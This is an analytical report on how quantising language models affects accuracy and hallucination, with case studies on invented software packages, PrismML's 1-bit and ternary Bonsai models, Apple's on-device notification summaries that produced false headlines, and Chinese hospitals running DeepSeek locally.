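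Rounding is more likely to have changed when the model suggests a package at all than to have improved its memory for packages. If its memory had improved, its rate should have fallen on the other prompts too. Instead, between 8 and 4 bits, the rate rose from 70% to 80% on MBPP and from 51% to 60% on the package descriptions.

Some of the other rates are based on very few packages. At 4 bits, the 3-billion-parameter model suggested only 125 packages for the 974 MBPP prompts, and three of them existed. In another test it suggested 90. Its full-precision rate on Stack Overflow, exactly one third, may be based on only a handful of packages, so the size of the increase to 92.1% is uncertain. The 92.1% figure is more reliable because it is based on 1,568 packages.

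Haque and colleagues' method of checking addresses also inflates the rates somewhat. They acknowledge that programmers can install some Go packages whose address does not respond to an ordinary web request. But this error would affect the rates at every precision, and could hardly explain the difference between 41% and 96%.

It is unclear whether the small models were recalling fewer packages or had stopped working properly. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, about 4,750 suggestions on Stack Overflow prompts counted as invented, and 1,372 of them were file paths, not web addresses. Khan and colleagues saw something similar in a general Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters, which had to answer questions with A, B, C or D. The probability it put on those four letters fell from 79% at full precision to 57% at 4 bits, which means it was getting worse at following the answer format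 as well as at answering correctly.

Some of the rise to 96% is therefore probably due to a general breakdown in the model's output. A programmer gets a useless command whether or not the false name is plausible, but an attacker can exploit only a plausible one, so the security risk may have grown less than the headline rate.

### What other studies find at 4 bits

Khan and colleagues used plain rounding to compress two small Qwen models and tested each on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. At 8 bits both lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, and at 6 bits they lost nothing. At 4 bits the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell by 5.6 points and the 0.6-billion-parameter model by 14.3, to 35.1%. At 3 bits both scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The package study used a quite different task but showed the same pattern, with compression harmless at 8 bits and severely damaging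 at 4 bits in the smallest models.

They also replaced the rounding errors in the 0.6-billion-parameter model with random noise of the same strength. The model scored 38.6% with one sample of noise and 33.4% with another, and its score with rounding fell between the two. Plain rounding therefore seems to do about as much harm as random noise. This fits the estimate that networks store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. In principle, 4 bits should be enough, but a method that ignores which weights matter wastes much of that capacity.

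Compression harms larger models less. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters recalled simple facts, such as who someone's father is, after compression with GPTQ, AWQ or bitsandbytes. Models at 8 bits recalled about as much as the originals under both methods tested at that precision. At 4 bits, recall dropped with every method, and it dropped more in the smaller of two models from one family, but Wang and colleagues describe the loss as modest. The loss was greatest for facts that the original model already recalled unreliably.

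In tests with two-step questions, such as asking for the birthplace of a book's author, compression made models up to 30% worse at finding the first link (here, the author) and about 4% worse on average at getting from there to the final answer. Overall accuracy still fell very little, by 0.77% on average for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Bitsandbytes, the library Haque and colleagues used, preserved recall best of the three methods, so a poor choice of library can't be the whole reason for their results. The size of the models matters, and so does the task, because recalling a well-known person's father is easier than reproducing a rarely seen web address letter by letter. Wang and colleagues measured only whether the model got the fact right, so their results don't show how often a compressed model invents an answer when it could have declined.

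A measure of confidence often determines whether a model declines to answer or software withholds its answer. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which 4-bit rounding with GPTQ made confidence a worse guide to correctness, especially on questions where the original model was already unsure and a warning would help most. According to *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), average confidence usually changes little, but one 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits lost 11% of its confidence on a test of everyday physical reasoning and 13% on a test of toxic language.

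Confidence can also fail in less obvious ways. At 4 bits, the 0.6-billion-parameter model of Khan and colleagues often chose an answer by its position. Asked what would be most useful at home in a power failure, it answered "A" in all four orders of the options, whether A stood for flashlights and batteries or for hats and sunscreen. Averaging the model's probabilities over the four orders raised its accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8% and shrank the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 33 percentage points to 9. But this method requires running the model four times for each question, and most real requests don't come with a list of options to shuffle.

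An organisation can reduce part of the harm from compression by testing the compressed model it will use. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes software that answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The software sets this threshold from sample questions to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. When the researchers set the threshold on the compressed model, the error rate stayed below the limit at 8 and 4 bits. The share of questions the software answered changed more than the error rate did. A hospital that compressed its model but kept the old threshold would have no assurance that the error rate would stay below the limit.

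Some evidence also suggests that 4-bit models keep an internal signal of what is true. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters true and false answers to read and trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside the network. Excluding one easy artificial test, the classifier was correct in 80% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and test. However, the false answers came from existing test sets, and a model's own inventions may be harder to catch. Aiersilan also did not test the uncompressed models, so the study can't show whether compression weakened the signal.

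### A larger model at fewer bits, or a smaller one at more

A buyer with a fixed amount of memory can fill it with a large, heavily compressed model or a smaller one at higher precision. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the larger model was more accurate when compressed to 4 bits, but not to 3. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits scored 61.8% and needs about 0.9 GB if all its weights are compressed. The 0.6-billion-parameter model at 16 bits scored 49.4% and needs 1.2 GB. At 3 bits, the larger model needs 0.7 GB and does no better than guessing, while the smaller one at 8 bits needs 0.6 GB and scored 48.7%.

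For invented packages, the results of Haque and colleagues favour the smaller model at 8 bits. Halving the bits allows twice the parameters, which gives two pairs of equal size among their models:

| Weights take about | Prompts | Smaller model at 8 bits | Larger model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GB (1.5 and 3 billion parameters) | Stack Overflow | 44% | 92% |
| | MBPP | 50% | 98% |
| | Package descriptions | 47% | 88% |
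| 7 GB (7 and 14 billion parameters) | Stack Overflow | 34% | 37% |
| | MBPP | 70% | 71% |
| | Package descriptions | 51% | 59% |

The smaller model invented a lower share of its packages in all six comparisons, though two of the differences at 7 GB are too small to matter. The 3-billion-parameter model may also have been poor at this task, since it suggested so few packages above 4 bits. Still, a buyer who chose by accuracy on multiple-choice questions could pick the model that invents a larger share of its packages. Six comparisons from one model family and one library aren't conclusive, but they are a good reason to test both options on the work the buyer needs done.

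### A 27-billion-parameter model on a phone

PrismML, a company founded by researchers from the California Institute of Technology, has gone furthest in arguing for large, heavily compressed models. In July 2026 it released two compressed versions of Qwen3.6 27B, which takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* describes a "1-bit" version, in which each weight is −1 or +1 multiplied by a scale shared across its group, and a "ternary" version, which also allows 0.

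A weight with two possible values takes 1 bit to store, and one with three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The scales add 0.125 bits per weight, as one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights would. The totals are 1.125 and 1.71 bits per weight, which give files of 3.9 and 5.9 GB. An ordinary "4-bit" build, which stores some weights at more than 4 bits, takes 18 GB.

Only the 1-bit version is practical on a phone. PrismML reports that an iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets an app use about 6 GB for a model, and the ternary version would leave almost none of that for the text of the conversation. Constantin (2026), in *Apple eyes PrismML's on-device AI for the iPhone*, reported that Apple was in early talks with PrismML.

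PrismML compared both versions with the original on 15 tests. The averages include the following categories:

| Tests | Original | Ternary | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Using software tools | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| All 15 tests | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

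PrismML says the ternary and 1-bit versions retain 95% and 90% of the original's performance. The loss looks larger when measured by errors. The original misses 15 points out of 100, the ternary version 19.5 and the 1-bit version 23.9, about 60% more than the original. PrismML also says tool use stays within a few points of full precision, but the 1-bit version loses 14 points.

Reporting a compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's overstates how much ability it kept, most of all when guessing earns a good score. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) reports that a ternary model kept 89% of its original's score on a reading test, 34.0% against 38.3%. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. The original scored 13.3 points above guessing and the ternary model scored 9.0 above it, about two thirds as much.

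None of PrismML's categories measures how often the model invents facts or declines to answer. PrismML's scores also come from a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. Neurohive's news report *Bonsai 27B* puts the 1-bit version's speed on an iPhone 17 Pro Max at about 11 tokens per second, or about 660 per minute. Other phone models lost most of their score when Artificial Analysis cut off their reasoning after a minute.

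PrismML's method beats ordinary compression of the same model. According to its model card, *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, a conventional 2-bit build is larger than both Bonsai versions and scores lower on the tests, averaging 72.7. But for a buyer with 6 GB to spare, the realistic alternative to Bonsai is a model with fewer parameters at 4 bits, not that 2-bit build.

In *Qwen3.6 27B Binary/Ternary release by Prism-ML*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user compared both Bonsai versions with Google's Gemma 4 12B, a 4-bit model that went through quantization-aware training. The user ran all three on a consumer graphics card and found Gemma much faster and its answers better. The 1-bit Bonsai reasoned at great length about the simplest questions, while the ternary version, which the user calls 2-bit, was less hesitant but often wrong. These are one person's impressions, without scores,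 but they suggest that a model with about half as many parameters can be a better use of the same memory if its developer trained it for 4 bits. They also suggest that heavy compression may produce confident errors, which PrismML's tests don't measure.

On a machine with slow memory, speed can instead favour a ternary model. *Ternix* (2026) describes one with 9 billion parameters in a 2.53 GB file, slightly larger than the 2.02 GB file of a 4-bit model with 3 billion. On a laptop processor, the ternary model generated 32 tokens per second and the 3-billion-parameter model generated 24. An ordinary 4-bit model with 9 billion parameters needed 6.17 GB and generated fewer than 10 tokens per second.

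PrismML's later releases show how much a good average can hide. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B*, from September 2026, announced a ternary version of the newer Qwen3.8 27B that kept 98.2% of the original's benchmark performance, and called the compression nearly lossless. Two months later, PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* published results on longer jobs, in which a model works through many steps with software tools:

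| Test | Original | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| DeepSWE (harder software tasks) | 30.1 | 0 | 27 |
| LiveCodeBench (single programming problems) | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

Bonsai 2 was within four points of the original model on single programming problems but solved none of the harder software tasks. PrismML attributes this to small errors compounding over many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 50 steps without a mistake in 61% of attempts. At 97% per step, that falls to 22%.

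Bonsai 2.5 is also 5.9 GB but recovers most of the loss, so the number of bits was not the main cause. A company that installed Bonsai 2 in September as a near-perfect copy would have had to find the problem in its own work or wait until late November for a version that mostly fixed it.

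## Apple's on-device notification summaries

Since late 2024, newer iPhones have shortened incoming notifications using a language model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on the phone. Within days of the feature's British launch, a summary under the BBC's name falsely stated that a murder suspect had shot himself. The model had the BBC's own alert to work from, so the error can't be due only to a lack of stored facts, which is the main weakness of small models on closed-book questions.

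### The model of 2024

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones, tablets and computers, in June 2024. Apple (2024) described two of its language models, one with about 3 billion parameters that runs on the device and a larger one that runs on Apple's servers. The small model stored some weights at 2 bits and others at 4, for an average of 3.7, which reduced their size from 6 GB to about 1.4 GB. On an iPhone 15 Pro, it processed each input token in about 0.6 milliseconds and generated 30 tokens per second. At those speeds, it could turn 200 tokens of notifications into a 15-token summary in roughly 0.6 seconds.

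Apple reported that adapters, small sets of extra weights that the phone loads on top of the main model, restored all the accuracy lost in compression. Adapters also specialise the model for a single task. Apple used distillation to train them for summaries of emails, messages and notifications. Its larger server models wrote the training examples, and Apple kept only the good ones.

Before the launch, graders scored 750 summaries for each type of use, including summaries of several items at once. A summary counted as poor if it failed on any of five dimensions. Apple reported that its model did better than a comparable model and acknowledged that summaries occasionally dropped important nuance.

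A sample of 750 is large enough to compare two models but too small to rule out rare errors. Suppose one summary in 10,000 contains a serious false claim. A test of 750 summaries would then have a 93% chance of containing no such claim. At the same error rate, if 100 million devices each showed ten summaries a day, users would receive 100,000 summaries with serious false claims daily.

Apple also instructed its models not to invent things. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted Apple's instructions for its AI features, which included "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information." Such instructions may change how a model words its output, but they don't give it a way to check a summary against the original.

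### False headlines under real names

On 21 November 2024, an iPhone merged three New York Times alerts on different subjects into one notification that began "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. A ProPublica journalist drew attention to the mistake, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, but the BBC could not independently verify the screenshot of the notification.

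Apple began releasing the features in Britain on 11 December. That same week, a summary of three BBC alerts opened with "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom police had arrested over the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The other two parts, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment publicly. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called on Apple to remove the feature, as Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature* reported.

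More errors followed in January. According to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025), one summary of BBC alerts stated that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before the final had started. Another stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, when the BBC's story was about a Brazilian player.

Apple then promised an update that would label the summaries as its own. Until then, only a small icon had distinguished them from the publisher's words. heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* reports that Apple also told the BBC the feature was optional and asked users to report unexpected summaries. Elsewhere, Apple stressed that the features were still in beta, meaning they were unfinished and being tested. Publishers could not turn off the summaries of their own alerts. Futurism's *Poisoned Apple* quotes the journalist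 Geoffrey Fowler, who complained that news organisations "have no power over what iOS does" to their alerts.

Later in January, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Its spokesperson promised improvements in a future update, according to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The summaries stayed on for all other apps, now in italics and with a warning that they might contain mistakes. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* adds that users could now turn summaries off from the lock screen.

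The suspension did not address errors in private notifications. Heise online had already described a summary that misreported a message about a hard hike as a suicide. In March 2025, One Foot Tsunami's *Notification Summary Miscues* reported that an email about a $4.27 order had been summarised as being about a $427 order. A user could easily check the order amount, but might make a frightened phone call about the supposed suicide before reading the original message.

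### Why it is hard to shorten a short text

Notifications are hard to summarise in large part because they are only a sentence or two long, although their length makes the task look easy. An editor has already cut whatever a headline doesn't need, so almost every remaining word matters. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* identifies the basic problem as having to make an even shorter text from very little information. The software doesn't open the app or follow the link to the article, and heise online expects that doing so would be hard to reconcile with Apple's focus on data protection.

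Merging several notifications leaves even less space for each one. Reece (2024), a user who liked the feature enough to keep it on, thought it had problems when it reduced several notifications to a list with a few words for each. The Netanyahu and Mangione errors both came from summaries that combined three notifications. But lack of space can't be the only cause, because "Netanyahu arrest warrant" would have been accurate and only one word longer than what the phone displayed.

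Chatbot users know that software wrote the reply to their question, and they are usually paying attention when it arrives. Apple's notification summaries are opt-in, as MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025) notes, but once turned on they appear without a further request, and a user may only glance at them on a locked phone. Apple promotes the summaries as a way to reduce interruptions, and one that works as intended often saves the user from opening the original. If the summary is wrong, a user who doesn't open the original is left with the error.

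Withholding a doubtful summary does very little harm, because the phone can display the original notification instead and the user loses a few seconds of reading time. When a model can't answer a medical question, by contrast, the doctor gets nothing from it. Showing original notifications more often would have protected users with little inconvenience, provided that the software could tell which summaries were doubtful.

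### The return in iOS 26, with a 2-bit model

Apple restored news summaries in test versions of iOS 26 in the summer of 2025, although the BBC had asked it not to. Users could now turn summaries on or off separately for news and entertainment apps, communication apps, and all other apps. Anyone who turned on the news category saw a red warning that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines", according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*. Early results were still odd, and heise online reproduces a summary of five news items that ended with the words "smell and age intelligence".

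The 2025 software also brought a new on-device model, again with about 3 billion parameters. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Apple, 2025) reports that Apple compressed most of the model to 2 bits per weight, which reduces the weights to roughly 0.75 GB. Apple used quantization-aware training to limit the loss of quality.

The four values that a 2-bit weight can take are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, each multiplied by a scale:

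scale = f × largest weight, ignoring its sign ÷ 1.5

Training adjusts the factor f along with the weights. For example, a set of weights might be mostly small, with one outlier of 3.50. If f were 1, the available values would be ±3.50 and ±1.17, so a weight of 0.04 would become 1.17. If f were 0.2, the values would be ±0.70 and ±0.23, which would shrink the outlier to 0.70 but keep the other weights much closer to their original values. Apple found that training was steadier with four values balanced around zero than with a set running from −2 to 1. After compressing the model, Apple froze the main weights and trained an adapter to recover some of the lost quality.

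Apple published the remaining loss on two tests, one of general knowledge (MMLU) and one of following instructions (IFEval). It also gave results for its server model, which it compressed less and without retraining the weights:

| Model | Bits per weight | General knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device, original | 16 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| On-device, compressed | 2 | 64.4 | 82.3 |
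| Server, original | 16 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Server, compressed | 3.6 | 79.2 | 90.2 |

These losses are small for a 2-bit model, though they look somewhat larger when measured by errors. After compression, the on-device model made about 11% more errors on the knowledge test and 19% more on the instruction test. The server model's scores barely fell, but it is both larger and less compressed, so the table can't show which difference preserved them. Neither test measures whether a summary is faithful to its source. The knowledge score also matters less for this product than it would for a chatbot, and Apple writes that it did not design the on-device model as a source of general world knowledge.

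Apple's 2-bit compression did not cause the false BBC and New York Times headlines that made the feature notorious, because they appeared months before Apple introduced the 2-bit model. The headlines came from the first-generation model, which by Apple's account had lost no accuracy at 3.7 bits per weight. The more extreme 2-bit compression may have contributed to later errors.

### Guessing what the text leaves open

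The most detailed outside measurements are in *On-Device Foundational Biases* (February 2026), by AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates AI products. Its researchers ran Apple's model through the interface Apple offers to app developers. They wrote texts that deliberately left something unspecified, had the model summarise them, and counted how often the summary filled it in.

The largest test used 70,000 scenarios, each with two people in different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would leave the question open. In 77% of cases, Apple's model attached the pronoun to one of the two people without support from the text. Its guesses followed gender stereotypes, such as a female nurse or a male surgeon, in 52% of all summaries and went against them in 25%.

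A second test had 900 scenarios about other social traits, including age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes some of them. In one, a text mentioned two clients, one of whom had tested positive, but didn't specify which. Apple's model assigned the result to the client described as gay. In another, one of two panellists was unfamiliar with the topic, and the summary identified this person as the panellist of short stature.

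AI Forensics gave the same 900 scenarios to Gemma3-1B, an open-weight model from Google with about a third as many parameters as Apple's model. The last row of the table below is the product of the two percentages above it.

| | Apple's on-device model | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 3 billion | 1 billion |
| Summaries with an invented association | 15% | 6% |
| Share of those that matched a stereotype | 72% | 59% |
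| Stereotyped inventions among all summaries | about 11% | about 3.5% |

A small number of parameters doesn't explain such errors on its own, because the Google model has fewer parameters and made fewer than half as many errors. The explanation based on storage doesn't apply here either, because memorised facts wouldn't reveal which client tested positive. The model only has to detect that the text doesn't specify this and keep the summary equally vague. Developers can train a model to do that, just as they can train one to decline questions it can't answer.

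The comparison does not rule out an effect of model size. The two models come from different companies and were trained differently, and a larger Gemma might have done better still. A model that copies more of the original wording will invent less, even if its summaries are longer or clumsier. Apple's compression to 2 bits may also account for some of the difference.

AI Forensics also found errors of omission, which can slant the news even when a summary contains no false statement. The researchers wrote 200 fictional news stories, made four versions of each that differed in the main character's ethnicity, and had the model summarise every version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries. The summaries mentioned the character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian.

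These percentages don't measure how often summaries of ordinary iPhone notifications are wrong. AI Forensics notes that it built the scenarios to probe for bias and that real messages may contain fewer ambiguous pronouns. AppleInsider considers this the study's biggest flaw. Someone reading a friend's message, or a summary of it, often knows from context whom it is about.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of Apple's on-device model, notes that the developer interface provides the general-purpose version, without the private adapter that Apple trained for summaries. That adapter might reduce the model's guessing, or it might increase it if its training examples favoured short, definite sentences. The study is therefore strong evidence about how the base model handles ambiguity, but weaker evidence about the notification summaries users see.

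### An invented word and a new generation of models

In May 2026, a Reddit user asked whether anyone else was getting fake words in their summaries. The user's screenshot showed a weather app notification that began "Imbixtent light rain for the hour". kltechs' *Is Apple Intelligence Making Up Words Now?* (2026) notes that the user didn't show the original alert, so nobody can tell what the model was shortening. "Intermittent" is an obvious guess for the first word.

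Language models can produce nonexistent words because many tokens are only fragments of words, and the model can put a wrong fragment in the middle of a word. Heavily compressed models sometimes make this kind of error, and Apple's had been compressed to 2 bits by then. But one screenshot can't establish the cause or how common the fault is. The fault was also less harmful than the false headlines, since readers can spot the mistake at once.

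A month later, Apple announced its third generation of models, which it built in collaboration with Google. The generation includes AFM 3 Core, which has 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion and loads 1 to 4 billion of them at a time from flash storage. Some of the loaded parameters stay active for every request, which limits how much the device has to move into working memory. Apple sets the number of active parameters in advance for each use. The number is 1 billion for speech and dictation, but Apple doesn't give one for notification summaries in its announcement or say which model writes them.

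The larger store could help with requests that depend on knowledge. Its value for notification summaries is less clear, because the model would still be given only a few lines of text and use at most 4 billion parameters to process them. Less capable phones run the 3-billion-parameter model instead.

In Apple's published results, its own graders compared pairs of answers from AFM 3 Core and its 2025 predecessor. They preferred the new model's answer on 45.6% of prompts and the older model's on 23.3%, with no preference on the remaining 31%. The graders assessed truthfulness, but the published preference combines it with presentation and following instructions, so a fluent summary with an invented detail could beat a dull, accurate one. The results therefore don't show how often the new model hallucinates.

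Apple promised more benchmarks in a technical report later that summer. It released the new generation to the public on 14 September 2026, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026). Two years after the false headlines, users have better warnings and more settings. However, neither Apple nor anyone else appears to have published a test of how accurate notification summaries are in iOS 27, so users have no error rate to help them decide whether to use the summaries.

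### The phone, the training or the product

Apple had good reasons to run the model on the phone. Notifications include private information such as bank alerts, medical appointments and messages from family, and a summary has to appear almost immediately. Apple could have used Private Cloud Compute, its system of confidential servers, which already handled heavier requests. But sending every notification there would have required a connection each time and a great deal of server capacity, because Apple Intelligence runs on hundreds of millions of devices.

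No one has published summaries of the same notifications by Apple's small and large models, so the number of errors that choice caused is unknown. Apple used the server models to write training examples, which suggests that it considered their summaries better. But in summarisation rankings of larger cloud models, the more capable models aren't always more faithful to the text. A larger model would also have received the same few words, not the article behind them.

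The evidence that the training is at fault is more direct, at least for invented associations, because Gemma3-1B made fewer of them with a third of the parameters. The news errors may have a similar origin. A warrant often leads to an arrest, and Nadal is far more famous than the tennis player in the BBC's story. In both cases the model may have replaced what the text reported with something more familiar. Nobody has tested this interpretation on the original alerts.

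These mistakes became false news mainly because of how Apple designed the feature. Apple chose to include news apps, to combine unrelated alerts into one summary with a few words for each, and to display the result under the publisher's name with only a small icon to mark it as a summary. Running the model on a phone did not require any of these choices. Apple stopped the false headlines in January 2025 by switching off news summaries, without having to improve the model.

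Privacy was also a weak reason to summarise news on each phone, because a BBC alert is public and every subscriber receives the same text. The BBC could have supplied a shorter version, or Apple could have summarised the alert once on a server and had an editor check the result. Willison argued in December 2024 that leaving headline summaries to a language model without human review was irresponsible. On-device processing makes advance review impossible, because neither Apple nor the publisher sees a summary before the user does.

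The case for a local model is much stronger for private messages, because nobody else should be reading them. Apple could reduce errors in these summaries by training the model to preserve ambiguity and by showing the original whenever a message is short enough to fit on the screen. It could also run its phone and server models on the same set of volunteers' notifications and publish both error rates, which would show how much accuracy Apple loses by summarising on the device.

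## DeepSeek on hospital servers in China

A hospital with its own server room can run as large a model as it can pay for, whereas Apple's model had to fit into a phone. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek also released smaller, distilled versions with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Within months, hundreds of Chinese hospitals had installed R1 or a distilled version on their own machines.

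### A rush of installations

For their 2025 review, *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and social media accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. They dated the first installation to 10 February 2025 and counted 37, in 33 hospitals, within a month. Nationwide, at least 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek by early March, according to Shen's May 2025 news report, *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'*. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) puts the number at over 830 by June, including 445 at the tertiary level, the highest of China's three.

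To explain how quickly hospitals adopted DeepSeek, Jiang and colleagues point to its free licence and to social media, which made hospitals afraid of seeming behind the times. Wang and Zhou found no policy document requiring all tertiary hospitals to adopt AI by 2025, although several articles claimed that the government had required this.

Hospitals ran the models locally mainly to protect patients' records. In *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) found that every surveyed hospital that disclosed its method had chosen a local installation. They attribute this partly to government rules and partly to the difficulty of removing identifying details from records before sending them elsewhere. A local installation also makes the hospital responsible for its own security, and according to Shen, medical researchers have warned that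 many hospitals lack the infrastructure for this.

### Which versions the hospitals ran

Lv and colleagues collected announcements that hospitals made on the messaging app WeChat between January and March 2025. They studied China's 20 top-ranked hospitals, six of which disclosed the size of their model, and ten early adopters from other hospital levels.

| Version (parameters) | Top 20 hospitals that disclosed the size | Ten other hospitals |
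|---|---|---|
| 671 billion | 5 | 2 |
| 70 billion | 0 | 3 |
| 70 and 32 billion | 0 | 1 |
| 32 billion | 1 | 4 |

These counts come from the paper's hospital-by-hospital lists, because its text gives different totals for the ten. One of the five top hospitals with the full model also ran the 70-billion-parameter version.

Sixteen hospitals are too few to estimate national shares, and the sample includes no village clinics or community health centres, which may have used even smaller models. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* (2025) describes versions with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters as a cost-effective option for such places.

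Lv and colleagues give two reasons for the pattern. Top hospitals have more money, and lower-level hospitals use the model mostly for paperwork, which in their view doesn't need a large one. They inferred these reasons without asking the hospitals. Two of the researchers work for a company that builds medical systems on DeepSeek. The pattern also has exceptions, since the two lowest-ranked hospitals in the sample ran the 70-billion-parameter version while four higher-ranked ones ran the 32-billion-parameter version.

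Huashan Hospital in Shanghai offers more direct evidence that cost mattered. *DeepSeek reshaping healthcare in China's tertiary hospitals* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports that the hospital tested both the full model and the 70-billion-parameter version to find the best balance of cost and performance. Both kept the data on the hospital's internal network, so the hospital had no privacy reason to prefer the smaller one.

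ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, which summarises a 2025 Chinese trade report, reports that buyers of servers with DeepSeek already installed also chose low- and mid-range machines, while those for the full model sold poorly. Many early customers were state companies and local governments that wanted to announce they had adopted DeepSeek. They did not consider whether the full or a distilled version would be better value.

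### What it costs to run the full model

R1 has 671 billion weights, which DeepSeek published at 8 bits (one byte) each, so they take up 671 GB. The largest common version of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre graphics card, has 80 GB of memory. The hospital would need nine of these cards for the weights alone, but servers usually hold eight.

| Model | Bits per weight | Size of weights | Graphics cards needed for the weights |
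|---|---|---|---|
| Full R1 | 8 | 671 GB | 9 with 80 GB |
| Full R1 | 4 | 336 GB | 5 with 80 GB |
| 70 billion, distilled | 4 | 35 GB | 1 with 80 GB |
| 32 billion, distilled | 4 | 16 GB | 1 with 24 GB |

A hospital that wants to run the full model at 8 bits has to buy a second server or a newer type with more memory per graphics card. At 4 bits, the model fits on one eight-card server, leaving about 300 GB of memory for the text of doctors' conversations. The 32-billion-parameter version fits on a single gaming graphics card.

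Lv and colleagues estimate that the full model costs at least 2 million yuan (about $280,000) a year. They put the 70-billion version at 400,000 to 1 million yuan ($56,000 to $140,000) and the 32-billion version at 100,000 to 300,000 yuan ($14,000 to $42,000). The full model therefore costs roughly 7 to 20 times as much as the 32-billion version.

Most of the extra money buys memory. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs only slightly more calculation per token than the 32-billion version. But it uses different parameters for different tokens, so all 671 billion have to be kept in memory. Each open conversation also uses memory, so hospitals with many doctors need more. ChinAI mentions that the ready-made machines may not support enough simultaneous users in a large hospital.

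Lv and colleagues' estimate for the full model is flawed. They list eight A100 cards, which hold at most 640 GB, too little for the weights at 8 bits. They also give its graphics memory as 160 GB, which would leave less than 2 bits per weight. Versions compressed that far do exist, and *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Laser-Assisted Refractive Surgery*, a review of AI in eye surgery, mentions an R1 that needs just over 131 GB, or about 1.6 bits per weight.

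A hospital that reports running "the 671B model" may thus be running a heavily compressed copy. The survey records the number of parameters but not the number of bits used to store each one, and patients and doctors could not tell from the hospital's announcement which copy was in use. Large models tolerate compression better than small ones, but Bonsai 2, at similar precision, lost much of its ability on long tasks.

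### How much a distilled version loses

DeepSeek made the distilled versions by training existing open-weight models on R1's answers. The 32-billion-parameter version is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B trained this way. The training can teach a small model to reason step by step as R1 does, but the small model doesn't have room for everything R1 has stored. At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, the full R1 could hold at most about 168 GB of facts, and the 32-billion-parameter version could hold 8 GB.

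*Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* includes mathematics competition scores that show how well R1's reasoning ability transfers to a smaller model. An updated R1 solved 91.4% of the problems. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it, with just over 1% as many parameters, solved 86.0%. A model of the same size and family without the distillation solved 76.0%.

Like the phone-sized models' mathematics results, these scores don't measure stored facts. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-driven orthodontic education practices* describes the closest evidence on medical knowledge, a set of questions from 16 areas of dentistry. In Chinese, R1 had the highest score, 76%, and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B was close behind. In English, R1 scored 60%, while the Qwen models tested scored between 38% and 58%.

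The Chinese-language result favours the small model, and a Chinese hospital would mostly use the model in Chinese. But the test covered only one specialty and used the original Qwen model rather than DeepSeek's distilled version. It also doesn't show how often either model invented an answer when it could have declined.

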